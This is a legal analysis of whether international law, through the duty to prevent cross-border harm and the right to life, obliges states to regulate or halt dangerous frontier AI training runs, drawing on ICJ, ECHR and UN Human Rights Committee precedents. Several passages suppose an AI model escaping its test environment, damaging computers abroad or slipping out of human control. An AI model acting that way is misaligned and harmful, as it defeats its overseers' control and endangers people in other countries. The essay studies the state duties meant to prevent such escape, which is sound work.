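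A state harmed by AI may find causation easier to prove than a state harmed by climate change. Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular coal plant. If one company's AI system shut down hospitals in another country, investigators might well be able to identify the system, the developer and the home state, and there would be no need to divide the blame among nearly two hundred countries.

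The most important difference is that the Court was applying a duty that everyone agreed was about the environment. Its reasoning shows how a state can breach the duty of prevention by leaving private companies unregulated, but a claimant still needs *Corfu Channel* or a broad reading of the Prevention Articles to show that the duty covers software.

### What a diligent home state would have to show

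Suppose a company in a wealthy country plans to train a model that it expects to do weeks of programming work without supervision. During testing, the model will be able to run its own code and use the internet. Another government has evidence that the company's previous model got out of its test environment and damaged computers abroad, so it sends the home state a documented request for information about the new run. If the duty applies and a court uses the Prevention Articles as its guide, the home state would need the following kind of evidence.

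| Step | Good evidence of diligence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the risk | A law that makes developers report planned runs that may be dangerous | Officials learn of the run from the press |
| Authorization | A license for the run, with a new decision if the company gives the model more access or greatly enlarges the run | A building permit for the data center |
| Assessment | Tests and analysis of possible harm abroad, which a competent authority has reviewed | The company's own unchecked assurance |
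| Notification and consultation | Technical information for the other government, and a reasoned reply to its concerns | A press statement after release |
| Supervision | Inspections, incident reports, and a power to suspend the run that officials have shown they will use | A voluntary promise that nobody can enforce |

The home state may have some choice in how it meets these requirements. The climate opinion discusses assessment, notification and consultation under due diligence. A licensing requirement is less clearly part of customary law, and a government might argue that another control works just as well. The European Union's AI Act would supply some of the evidence through its rules on risk assessment and notification, but it does not require a license before training. The White House Accord is voluntary and would be poor evidence on its own.

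The duty would require more care from the United States or China than from a small country that hosts one data center. The International Law Commission says the care required depends on a state's economy, resources and system of government, and on how hazardous the activity is. But even a poor state must keep some watch over hazardous activities on its territory.

Notification would be awkward because a system that escaped control might affect every state, whereas the Commission expected most hazardous activities to affect a few. The Commission suggested that governments could share information through an international organization when many states are involved, and the UN would be an obvious choice. Article 14 lets a home state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith and discloses as much as it can.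 The company could therefore keep its code and the trained model secret, but the government would find it hard to justify hiding that the model had failed a safety test.

The six-month wait for replies is long for an industry in which companies release new models every few months. A home state would probably argue, and probably correctly, that the Commission invented the deadline and that it is not part of customary international law.

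A state that did all this would not be in breach just because the system caused harm anyway. Due diligence requires a state to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. The state also does not bear the risk of consequences nobody could have foreseen. But it cannot rely on ignorance if it never looked, because it has a continuing duty to identify activities on its territory that risk causing cross-border harm.

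### When would regulation have to become a halt?

The duty would normally require the home state to regulate training rather than stop it. The smelter at Trail kept running under controls. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ held that Uruguay was not obliged to delay construction once the period for negotiations with Argentina had ended. Under the Prevention Articles, a home state may go ahead with an activity over its neighbors' objections after consulting them in good faith.

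Article 10 lists factors for balancing the states' interests, and several favor the developer, including the activity's social, economic and technical advantages and its economic viability. The International Law Commission commented that prevention should not cost so much that the activity stops being viable. A government could argue that its AI industry will bring new medicines and higher incomes, and that a halt is the most expensive way to prevent harm.

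The home state may have to suspend a run for a reasonable period while it consults a worried government. It must also act if the developer breaks the terms of its license, and if necessary withdraw the license and prohibit the run. The Commission assumes that a state that refuses to license a run already under way will stop it.

The case for a longer halt rests on the rule that care must be proportional to the hazard. Under Article 10, states also weigh the degree of risk against the means available to prevent or repair the harm, and consider whether a different activity could bring the same benefits. Suppose a training run carried a foreseeable risk of mass death abroad, and nobody knew how to reduce that risk to a low level. A license with conditions would be useless, because no condition would work. Nobody could repair the harm, and if less powerful systems could deliver most of the medicines,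 the economic argument would be much weaker.

The home state would reply that a list of factors to weigh is not a prohibition. The Commission wrote the Articles for lawful activities that it expected to go ahead, and it left the final decision to the home state. Many researchers would also dispute that any planned run is as dangerous as this one.

The claimant has the better legal argument in this extreme case. A state must take "all appropriate measures", and if only refusing permission would work, it is hard to call a weaker measure appropriate. Article 9 leaves the final decision to the home state, but "without prejudice to the rights" of the states at risk, so that decision does not excuse a breach. But the claimant would have to prove that a specific training run was dangerous, which is much harder than showing that superintelligence is dangerous in general. Even then, the state would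 have to withhold permission only until the developer could show a way to control the system.

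## Can a state be in breach before any harm occurs?

Suppose a government lets a company begin a dangerous training run without checking it first, and the run ends without incident. If a state breaches its duty to prevent harm only when harm occurs, the government has not breached it. A government whose negligence led to a catastrophe would be in breach only once the catastrophe occurred. Other states could not demand that it stop, or take countermeasures, while the company was still building the system. By the time they could, an order to stop would be of little use, and in the worst case nobody would be left to seek one. If a state instead breaches the duty as soon as it fails to take care, other states have a claim while the company can still be stopped.

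### Waiting for the event

Under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that has to prevent a given event breaches that obligation when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event does. The rule resembles a traffic law that fines only drivers who run a red light and hit somebody, rather than every driver who runs one. Roberto Ago had proposed a blunter version in draft Article 23, which the International Law Commission took up in 1978. Under that draft, there was no breach unless the event followed the state's failure to prevent it. By 1999 the Commission had deleted the article but kept the sentence on when the breach occurs and how long it lasts.

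The ICJ applied the timing rule in the *Bosnian Genocide* case, holding that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide is actually committed (para. 431). The duty to act begins earlier, "at the instant that the State learns of" a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it.

A home state could rely on this passage to argue that nobody can hold it responsible until an AI system does significant harm abroad, even if it accepts that it already has a duty to prevent such harm.

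This passage is weaker support than it looks. The ICJ also said that it was not setting a rule for every duty to prevent, because the content of each duty depends on its wording. Just before the passage on timing, the court had described the duty to prevent genocide as one of conduct, meaning that a state must try to prevent genocide but need not succeed.

In *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result*, Longobardo argues that these two parts of the judgment conflict. If the law judges a state by its efforts, he reasons, the genocide cannot be part of the breach, and requiring one would add a third element to the two in Article 2. In his view, a genocide is only the practical reason another state would sue. He notes that James Crawford, who oversaw the completion of the Articles, supported the Court's conclusion on timing, but to do so had to argue that the duty was not one of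 diligent conduct.

Oyarzábal thinks the puzzle largely disappears for due diligence, because where a primary rule sets out the care a state must take, taking that care is itself the result the state owes. If he is right, a court could find a breach from the government's conduct, without waiting to see what the AI system does.

The duty to prevent cross-border harm is better read as an obligation of conduct. Article 14(3) concerns a duty to prevent "a given event", whereas Article 3 of the Prevention Articles, which UNIDIR describes as an obligation of conduct, also covers minimizing the risk. A state can fail to minimize the risk even if no harm occurs. In a 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that under customary law a state may be liable even if its breach causes no material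 damage. The treaty made sponsoring states liable only for actual damage, which the chamber called an exception to the customary rule.

The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment also weakens a common excuse in AI policy, that restraint is pointless because a rival country would build the system anyway. The ICJ held that Serbia could be in breach even if doing everything in its power would not have stopped the genocide, partly because several states together might succeed where one would fail. The excuse can still matter for compensation. The ICJ awarded Bosnia none for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide because it was not sufficiently certain that Serbia would have averted it by meeting its obligation.

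### A road beside a river

The best precedent for a breach without harm concerns Route 1856, a Costa Rican road that follows the San Juan River for 108 kilometers. Costa Rica had begun building it by the end of 2010. Nicaragua, which owns the river, complained that soil from the construction was washing into it.

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) assessed the risk as it stood when work on Costa Rica's road began. About half of the riverside stretch was within 100 meters of the bank, and some of it was within 5 meters. Almost a quarter of the road crossed formerly forested land, in an area exposed to hurricanes and close to protected wetlands. The Court concluded that the road posed a risk of significant cross-border harm, so Costa Rica should have carried out an environmental impact assessment before starting.

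Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment but produced no evidence of one. Its later studies did not help its case because they assessed the effects of stretches of road it had already built. It also pleaded an emergency, but it had issued the emergency decree after work began, and the project was taking years.

Nicaragua could not prove significant harm. The road had increased the sediment in the river by at most 2 percent, and there was no evidence of actual harm to its fish. The International Court of Justice still found, unanimously, that Costa Rica had violated international law by failing to carry out the assessment.

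If the duty of prevention covers AI, a home state that let a hazardous training run begin without an assessment would likewise be in breach from the start. A safety report that the developer published with the finished model would come too late, as Costa Rica's studies did.

But the Court dismissed Nicaragua's claim that Costa Rica had breached the substantive duty to prevent harm, because Nicaragua had not proved any significant harm. The judgment therefore also gives the home state some support. In a separate opinion, Judge Joan Donoghue thought that a failure of due diligence at the planning stage could make a state responsible even if its neighbor suffered no material damage. Until the Court adopts her view, a claimant would be wise to argue that the home state failed to assess the risk, and not just that it failed to prevent harm.

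There must also have been a risk to assess. Costa Rica had brought its own case over Nicaragua's dredging of the river, and the Court decided the two cases together. In *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice held that the dredging breached no procedural or substantive environmental obligations. The Court found that the dredging program posed no risk of significant cross-border harm, so Nicaragua did not need to carry out a full assessment. Likewise, a government would not be in breach for failing to assess an AI system that only sorts photos.

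The International Court of Justice declared that Costa Rica had violated its obligation, and a breach that leads only to a declaration is still an internationally wrongful act. The Court refused to order Costa Rica to restore the land, pay compensation or assess future works. It also saw no grounds for an order to cease, because the missing assessment was not harming Nicaragua's rights. A claimant that wanted to halt a training run would need to sue while the run was under way and ask for an interim order. Nicaragua asked for an interim order in 2013, but the Court refused because Nicaragua had not shown a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to its rights.

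*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), an ICJ case about the Danube, is more helpful to the home state. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory in November 1991, and in October 1992 it dammed the river and diverted the water. The ICJ held that the diversion was wrongful but the construction was not, since Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the works before it diverted the river. A home state could argue that a training run is similarly only preparation, because the developer can still delete the model.

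That argument is weak for a system that might escape during training. The Danube case also concerned whether the diversion itself was wrongful, whereas a claim about AI would more likely concern the home state's failure to take care beforehand. The Costa Rican road case is a closer precedent for that kind of claim.

### How likely must the harm be?

The harm need not be likely, because Article 2 of the Prevention Articles counts "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as a risk. The International Law Commission placed this at one end of a range, with a high probability of significant harm at the other. It used "significant" to mean more than detectable but not necessarily serious. It excluded activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is merely significant. It did not say how improbable a disaster has to be before a state may ignore it.

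The Commission's commentary refers to the combined effect of an accident's probability and its magnitude. The obvious way to combine the two is to multiply them. The figures in this table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates of the danger from any AI system.

| Possible event | Deaths if it happens | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accident | 100 | 90% | 90 |
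| Disaster | 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| The same disaster, much less likely | 100 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

By this measure, the 1% disaster is about 11,000 times as serious as the accident, although in 99 cases out of 100 it does not happen. Even the one-in-a-million disaster is slightly worse than the accident. That last result depends entirely on the probability, which nobody could measure for a new technology. If it were actually one in a hundred million, the expected deaths would fall from 100 to 1.

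The law considers both the probability and the severity of harm but doesn't multiply them. The accident and the 1% disaster would both count as risks, provided they threatened people in other countries, and the home state would have to take more care over the disaster. Some American judges have used multiplication to decide negligence. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that an owner is negligent if he fails to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of an accident times the loss. International law has no such formula for the duty of prevention. Article 10 of the Prevention Articles lists factors for states to balance but gives them no weights. A claimant therefore can't prove a breach by showing that the expected number of deaths is very high.

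The claimant also does not have to prove that disaster was certain or even probable. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the ICJ considered it enough for a failure to prevent genocide that Serbia was aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious danger that it would occur. Complicity would have required full knowledge that genocide was about to happen or was under way. The evidence of Serbia's awareness included a visit to Belgrade by the European Union negotiator Carl Bildt, who raised his concern about the people of Srebrenica with President Milošević. In a case about AI, a written warning from a developer's safety staff to their government might serve as similar evidence.

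### What a survey can prove

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified that the cause was human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first and so can't be more probable, which means at least part of the difference probably comes from the wording or from different people answering each version.

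In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) spent months debating such risks. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Individual views differ much more. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%. These people were not all describing the same event, but applying 0.01% and 25% to the hypothetical disaster above gives a range of 10,000 to 25 million expected deaths.

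Citations of these figures can also mislead. Druzin and colleagues report that over a third of researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that "these respondents" put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. The second figure appears to come from a different survey, with different respondents. The first survey asked whether such a catastrophe was plausible, not how likely it was.

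A court's more basic objection would be that the survey respondents were estimating the risk from AI in general over decades, not from a particular training run. A 5% chance that AI eventually destroys humanity doesn't mean that next month's training run has a 5% chance of doing so, because most of the danger might come from systems nobody has designed yet.

A trade dispute about beef shows how judges may treat an expert's risk estimate. The European Communities had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The scientist George Lucier estimated that one in a million women would get breast cancer from eating such meat. In its *Hormones* report of 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not based it on his own studies and it conflicted with the scientific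 studies before the panel.

The Appellate Body also said that responsible governments may sometimes act on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists, especially if lives are at stake. A government that wants to restrict AI therefore need not wait for a consensus, but this doesn't mean that a government that prefers the majority opinion has broken the law.

Surveys are better evidence of what a government knew. About a hundred experts produced the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, advised by a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It described wide disagreement among experts about whether humans could lose control of AI, which some considered implausible and others likely. After that, a government represented on the panel could hardly claim to be unaware of the possibility, and it would have a reason to examine large training runs.

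### Is precaution a rule of law?

The claimant might cite the precautionary principle to argue that uncertainty is no excuse. Druzin and colleagues call it a general principle of international law that now extends to any existential risk, though they accept that its exact legal contours are still debated.

The precautionary principle is usually cited from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration is not binding. Principle 15 is about protecting the environment, and states apply it "according to their capabilities". It also refers to a precautionary "approach", a term the United States prefers to "principle" because it sounds less like a legal rule.

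In the *Hormones* dispute, the European Communities argued that the precautionary principle had become customary law, or at least a general principle of law. The United States called it an approach, not customary law. Canada thought it might become a general principle in the future. The Appellate Body found it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide, but held that the principle did not release the Europeans from their treaty duty to base the ban on a risk assessment, and they lost the case. In a later WTO dispute, over genetically modified crops, the United States argued that precaution could not be a rule of international law because it had no single agreed formulation. In 2006, the panel declined to settle the matter.

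The American objection has some force. Under the Rio version, states cannot use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delaying protective measures. Stronger versions would ban an activity until its supporters prove it safe. A claimant who wants to stop superintelligence needs something much closer to these stronger versions, and a state does not accept them by accepting the Rio version. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof.

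The 2011 seabed opinion is the most favorable to the claimant. The chamber noted that more and more treaties included the precautionary approach, and saw "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law". That trend did not yet make the approach custom, but the chamber also treated precaution as an integral part of due diligence. When the evidence about an activity's effects is insufficient but there are plausible indications of potential risks, a state that disregards those risks fails to exercise due diligence.

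The ICJ did much the same in its 2025 climate opinion. It referred to a "precautionary approach or principle", used it to interpret states' obligations and included it in its account of due diligence. The court did not declare precaution a separate customary rule, so the old dispute over whether it is one remains open.

The claimant needs an independent precautionary principle only if the duty of prevention doesn't cover AI. If the duty does cover AI, due diligence already requires the home state to respond to plausible indications of danger. If it doesn't, the claimant would need precaution to be a rule in its own right, a position the United States has rejected. Precaution also doesn't determine which measure a government should take, since mandatory testing, a licensing system and a ban could each be a precautionary response to the same uncertain risk.

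### The physicists who might have destroyed the Earth

In the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, judges had to respond to the claim that lawful civilian research could end the world. CERN, a European research organization, built the collider under the border between Switzerland and France and planned to start it in 2008.

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government in Hawaii to halt American participation in the Large Hadron Collider until there had been an environmental review. They feared that the collider would create a black hole that swallowed the planet. The judge dismissed the case that September, holding that American law did not require a review because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the project and did not control it. An appeals court ruled against Wagner in 2010 because it considered his fear speculative and because the government's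 failure to write an environmental report would not be the cause of the Earth's destruction.

A woman in Germany wanted the government to use its influence at CERN to stop the experiments. The Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in February 2010. It held that she still had to show that the experiments could conceivably cause the damage she alleged, even if that damage was the destruction of the Earth, and that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough.

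No state sued Switzerland or France. If one had, the collider would have met several conditions of the Prevention Articles, since it was a lawful activity and the alleged harm was physical and would have crossed every border. But the claim would have failed because the evidence of risk was too weak. CERN's physicists noted in their 2008 safety review that cosmic rays had already caused as many such collisions on Earth as about a million LHC experiments, without destroying the planet. They also published the review before the collider started, whereas Costa Rica began its studies after it started building its road.

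One weakness of the review was that CERN was assessing its own machine. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) raises a subtler problem. If scientists calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, the chance that they have made a mistake may be much larger, so the calculation alone can't justify so much confidence. The cosmic ray argument is less exposed to this objection than a purely theoretical calculation, because it relies on billions of years of actual collisions.

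An AI developer cannot point to anything like the cosmic rays, because nothing like a superintelligent system has ever existed. Nearly all physicists also dismissed the danger from the collider, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that their own technology could be catastrophic. A government that challenged a training run could probably show the conceivable link between experiment and disaster that the German court required. The American court's point about causation would be harder to answer, because the government would have to show that a proper assessment would have changed what the developer did. But that point concerns compensation, and Costa Rica was in breach without any such proof.

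## Does the right to life oblige states to restrain AI developers?

Governments owe human rights duties to people, including their own, and the right to life protects people whether the danger comes from a chemical plant or a computer program. By contrast, states owe each other the duty to prevent cross-border harm, and lawyers disagree about whether that duty covers harm from software. Druzin and colleagues rely on the right to life in the fullest published case that governments already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

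### From precaution to regulation

Their argument has six steps:

1. Many AI researchers think AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the harm would be irreversible.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment.
3. The right to life binds states through treaties and as custom. It requires a state to protect people's lives as well as to refrain from killing them.
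4. The duty to protect life covers threats from private companies and threats that no human controls. It also covers people abroad if the threat comes from the state's territory.
5. Because of precaution, the duty applies to grave threats to society even when experts disagree about whether the threat is real.
6. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Human rights law places no direct legal duties on companies, so the argument depends mainly on the state's duty to protect people from them.

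Druzin and colleagues think the duty requires governments to keep assessing the risks of AI and to have laws and agencies that deter threats to life. Drawing on European cases about dangerous activities, they say a state must regulate an activity's licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. They also want states to cooperate with each other, and to investigate and prosecute those responsible if an AI system attacked humans without wiping them out. They leave the form of regulation to later work and do not claim that states must ban superintelligence.

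Druzin and colleagues come closer to supporting a ban in two passages. In one, they write that if nobody can design AI to respect the right to life, states must consider whether their ongoing AI programs are compatible with that right. In the other, they say governments should not authorize AI products until the possible adverse effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood. Probably no frontier developer could meet that condition today, so it would stop new releases. But the condition depends on a version of precaution that makes developers prove their products safe, and Druzin and colleagues concede that this version lacks sufficient international support. The condition would also restrict the sale of a model more clearly than its training.

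### What Article 6 requires

The main treaty text is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has more than 170 parties, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The article recognizes that every human being has "the inherent right to life", requires that the law protect this right, and forbids arbitrary deprivation of life.

The most detailed guide to Article 6 is *General comment No. 36* (2018) by the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the covenant. The Committee's chair at the time, Yuval Shany, called the comment a "rich and authoritative statement" of states' obligations (IDPC, *UN Human Rights Committee publishes new general comment*, 2018), but it is not binding. In 2010, in a case about the Congo's expulsion of a Guinean businessman, the ICJ said it would give the Committee's interpretations great weight.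 But in 2021, in a dispute between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the Court declined to follow another UN committee's reading of the racial discrimination convention. A home state can therefore reject a paragraph of the general comment if it has good legal reasons.

Several paragraphs help a claimant. States must adopt appropriate laws or other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies. They can breach this duty even if nobody dies. One case the Committee cites for this is that of Rodger Chongwe, a Zambian opposition politician whom police shot and wounded in 1997. The case gives a claimant only limited support, because a near-fatal shooting is a far more definite threat to life than a training run that might go wrong.

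The Committee also limits the duty to reasonable measures that "do not impose disproportionate burdens" on the state. A government could argue that closing its AI industry would be such a burden. It could add that AI may save lives, as Druzin and colleagues accept, and that the right to life also gives states a reason to fight disease. This is a good argument against a permanent ban but not against mandatory safety tests, which would cost much less and delay few medicines.

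In the general comment, the UN Human Rights Committee is stricter about weapons of mass destruction. It considers their threat or use incompatible with respect for the right to life, and says states must refrain from developing, producing and testing them. A claimant might argue that a system capable of killing everyone belongs in the same category. But the Committee added that states must act "in accordance with their international obligations", which ties these duties to disarmament law, and no treaty in force bans superintelligence. State practice also suggests caution, since eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are parties to the covenant and none has disarmed because of it.

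The Committee came closest to addressing AI development in its paragraph on autonomous weapons. It said states should not develop and operate such weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6. A similar rule for civilian AI would greatly help a claimant, but the Committee did not propose one.

UN Geneva (2018) reports that several states wanted the Committee to delete a paragraph on wars of aggression, arguing that it exceeded the Committee's mandate, but the Committee kept it. In October 2017, the United States objected to what the draft said about private companies and people abroad, the two points on which an AI claim most depends.

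### Is human extinction a foreseeable threat?

Since no international court has settled whether precaution is a general rule of international law, Druzin and colleagues need to show that human rights law has adopted it. They have good evidence for this in environmental matters. The UN Human Rights Committee tells states to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach", but in a paragraph on environmental damage and climate change. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the principle, thought in 2007 that general international law confined it to the environment. The EU's courts have extended precaution to public health, but they were applying EU law.

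To extend the environmental argument to AI, Druzin and colleagues argue that courts must interpret rights so that they protect people effectively. They quote Shany, who said that states must address the causes of a violation because it is not possible to intervene at the very last minute. That reasoning fits a system that might escape control, but it is also very broad. Almost any new duty would make the right to life more effective, so effectiveness alone can't show that states have accepted a duty to restrain AI developers.

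The court cases are less favorable than the article suggests. It cites the European Court of Human Rights on dangerous activities that posed only a potential threat, such as a waste-collection site. But the leading judgment concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul where methane exploded in 1993 and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned of the danger. A judgment on a reservoir near Vladivostok concerned a flood that had already swept through people's homes, although the applicants survived. The Court was deciding, after each disaster, what the authorities should have done before it. When people who lived near a Swiss nuclear power plant went to the Court beforehand, they lost in 1997 because they had not shown that the plant put them in specific and imminent danger. (They were claiming a right to a hearing, not the right to life.)

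The article also cites *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered the danger that rising seas posed to Torres Strait Islanders over the next 10 to 15 years. But in 2022 the Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands, though it found that Australia had breached other rights. A claimant who said that superintelligence was 15 years away would probably get the same result, and one who said it was two years away would have to prove it, perhaps with the developers' own forecasts.

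Two other European judgments support the claimant better. In one, from 2020, the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had violated the right to life by failing to take away a student's gun before he killed ten people at a college in Kauhajoki. The police could not have known that he posed a real and immediate threat to life, but they had seen his worrying posts online and could have taken the gun as a precaution. So the Court has required precaution outside environmental law. But nobody disputes that guns are dangerous, and Finland already had a licensing system that the police could use.

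In January 2025 the Court held that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to deal with the illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples. The residents did not have to prove that the pollution had caused their own illnesses. The Court referred to precaution, but only after noting that the authorities had long known of the general danger. The uncertainty was about how the pollution had affected each person, whereas for superintelligence, experts dispute the general danger itself.

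The argument from precaution is plausible but unproven. Human rights bodies have used precaution to judge how a state handled a known hazard, but not to establish that a disputed hazard of a new technology triggers the duty to protect life.

### How much choice would a government keep?

The climate ruling in *KlimaSeniorinnen* suggests what a court might order if the duty applied. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about global warming, which exposes them to dangerous heat waves. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. The court drew on its case law about the right to life but did not decide whether Switzerland had violated that right.

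Switzerland had missed its earlier emissions targets and had set no carbon budget or similar limit. The Court gave governments little freedom over whether to commit to cutting emissions, but a wide choice of methods. It also rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter. It did not require proof that better policies would have prevented the harm, only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing it.

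If the European Court of Human Rights treated AI as it treated climate change, a government with no rules for the most dangerous systems would probably be in breach. The government could choose between licensing, testing and liability laws, and a court would be unlikely to make it ban anything. The climate ruling could matter in Britain and France, which have frontier developers and are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, but it doesn't bind the United States or China. The ruling relied on settled climate science and on targets that Switzerland had set for itself, and few governments have comparable targets for AI.

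### To whom does a state owe the duty?

Under Article 2 of the covenant, a state must respect and ensure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads the word "and" literally, so a person must meet both conditions. A State Department legal memo (2014) quotes the American legal adviser telling the Committee in 1995 that the covenant "was not regarded as having extraterritorial application". The United States Government repeated that position in its *Observations of the United States of America* (2014) on a draft comment about detention.

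Harold Koh disagreed in the memo, which he wrote in 2010 as the State Department's legal adviser and the press published four years later. He thought the covenant restricted what American officials themselves did to people under their control abroad, but required a state to protect people from others only within its own territory. So even the more generous American reading would not help a foreigner abroad who complained about a private AI company in California.

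The UN Human Rights Committee goes much further, holding that a state owes the duty to everyone "over whose enjoyment of the right to life it exercises power or effective control". The Committee includes people abroad whose lives the state's activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way, and says states must regulate companies based in their territory to protect these people too. CGLJ's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably widens the usual test of whether the state controls the person.

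The Committee has since applied its test to the sinking of a migrant boat in the Mediterranean in 2013, outside Italian waters, in which more than 200 people drowned. It held that Italy had owed the passengers a duty because they had telephoned its authorities for help and an Italian navy ship was nearby, but several members dissented. People whom an AI system might one day harm have no such contact with the developer's home state. In an earlier case, Palestinian villagers complained that Canada had failed to regulate two Canadian companies that were building homes in an Israeli settlement. The Committee accepted that a state may have to regulate its companies' conduct abroad, but in 2017 it refused to hear the case because the villagers had not shown a close enough link to Canada.

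The European Court of Human Rights has rejected a test like the Committee's. On the day of the Swiss ruling, it decided *Duarte Agostinho*, a case that six young people from Portugal brought against their own country and 32 others. They argued that all 33 governments controlled the emissions that endangered them. The Court held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them, and it dismissed the claim against Portugal because they had not gone to the Portuguese courts first. It feared that the applicants' approach would turn the convention into a global climate treaty, with states owing duties to people almost anywhere. The same reasoning would defeat a Kenyan's claim against Britain over a model that a company trained in London.

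In a 2017 opinion, which Colombia had requested over large construction projects in the Caribbean, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that people abroad come under a state's jurisdiction if the state controls the activity that harms them. Druzin and colleagues rely on that opinion and say that the principle "clearly" applies to any threat to life from a state's territory. "Clearly" is too strong, because the European Court of Human Rights has refused to accept the principle and the United States has rejected it for decades.

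The disagreement over whether states owe a duty to people abroad matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters, because a system that killed everyone would also kill people on the state's own territory. On any reading of the covenant, the United States must protect the more than 300 million people on its territory. If it had to regulate AI for their sake, the same rules would protect everyone else from a global catastrophe. Since every party to the covenant has a legal interest in the others' compliance, another party could complain about the danger to Americans. But if an American model shut down hospitals only in Brazil, a claim under the covenant would depend on the disputed duty to people abroad.

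### Irreversible harm and peremptory norms

The Inter-American Court went further in a climate opinion published in July 2025. By four votes to three, it said that a peremptory norm forbids human conduct that could irreversibly damage the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends. Such a norm binds every state, even a persistent objector.

A claimant could argue that human extinction is at least as irreversible as the loss of a stable climate, and that a rule protecting the conditions for life should also protect the people who need them. But the Court's rule protects the ecosystem, which might survive human extinction. A norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as one, and four judges of a regional court cannot accept it on their behalf. When the ICJ gave its own climate opinion later that month, it did not describe the duty to protect the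 climate as peremptory. The United States and China are also not parties to the American Convention on Human Rights. The 2025 opinion therefore supports arguing for a future norm, but it is not good evidence of an existing one.

### Is the United States already in breach?

A more specific argument, from 2023, is that the United States, which ratified the covenant in 1992, is violating Article 6 by doing too little about AI. In a 2023 plan for AI research, the White House mentioned the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. According to the argument, this proves that the government could foresee the danger, and reasonable precautions were available, such as the licensing and supervision that the European Court of Human Rights expects for dangerous activities. The government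 was therefore in breach for not adopting them, even though nobody had died.

The sentence from the plan is useful evidence of what officials knew, but it described a long-term risk and gave no probability. It doesn't show that any particular company was about to create the danger. A government may also mention a possibility so that scientists will study it, without accepting that it is likely enough to require a law.

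The United States would find it harder to answer the claim that reasonable measures were available. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government would have difficulty arguing that such reports were too burdensome, because it had required them for more than a year. It could point to California's law of September 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The covenant applies to all parts of a federal country, so a state law can count toward the country's compliance. But California's law does not require developers to have a license to train models.

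Few people could bring this claim. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee, and it ratified the covenant with a declaration that people cannot enforce it directly in American courts. It did agree to let other states complain if they had made the same commitment. As of 2025 no state had used that procedure, and the Committee could only try to help the two governments settle. The Committee could also raise AI when it next reviews the American record, but its recommendations would not be binding.

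### China and customary law

China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. As a signatory it has only limited obligations, which do not include a duty under Article 6 to regulate its AI companies. The covenant applies in Hong Kong and Macau, where it was in force before China took over, though most Chinese AI developers work on the mainland.

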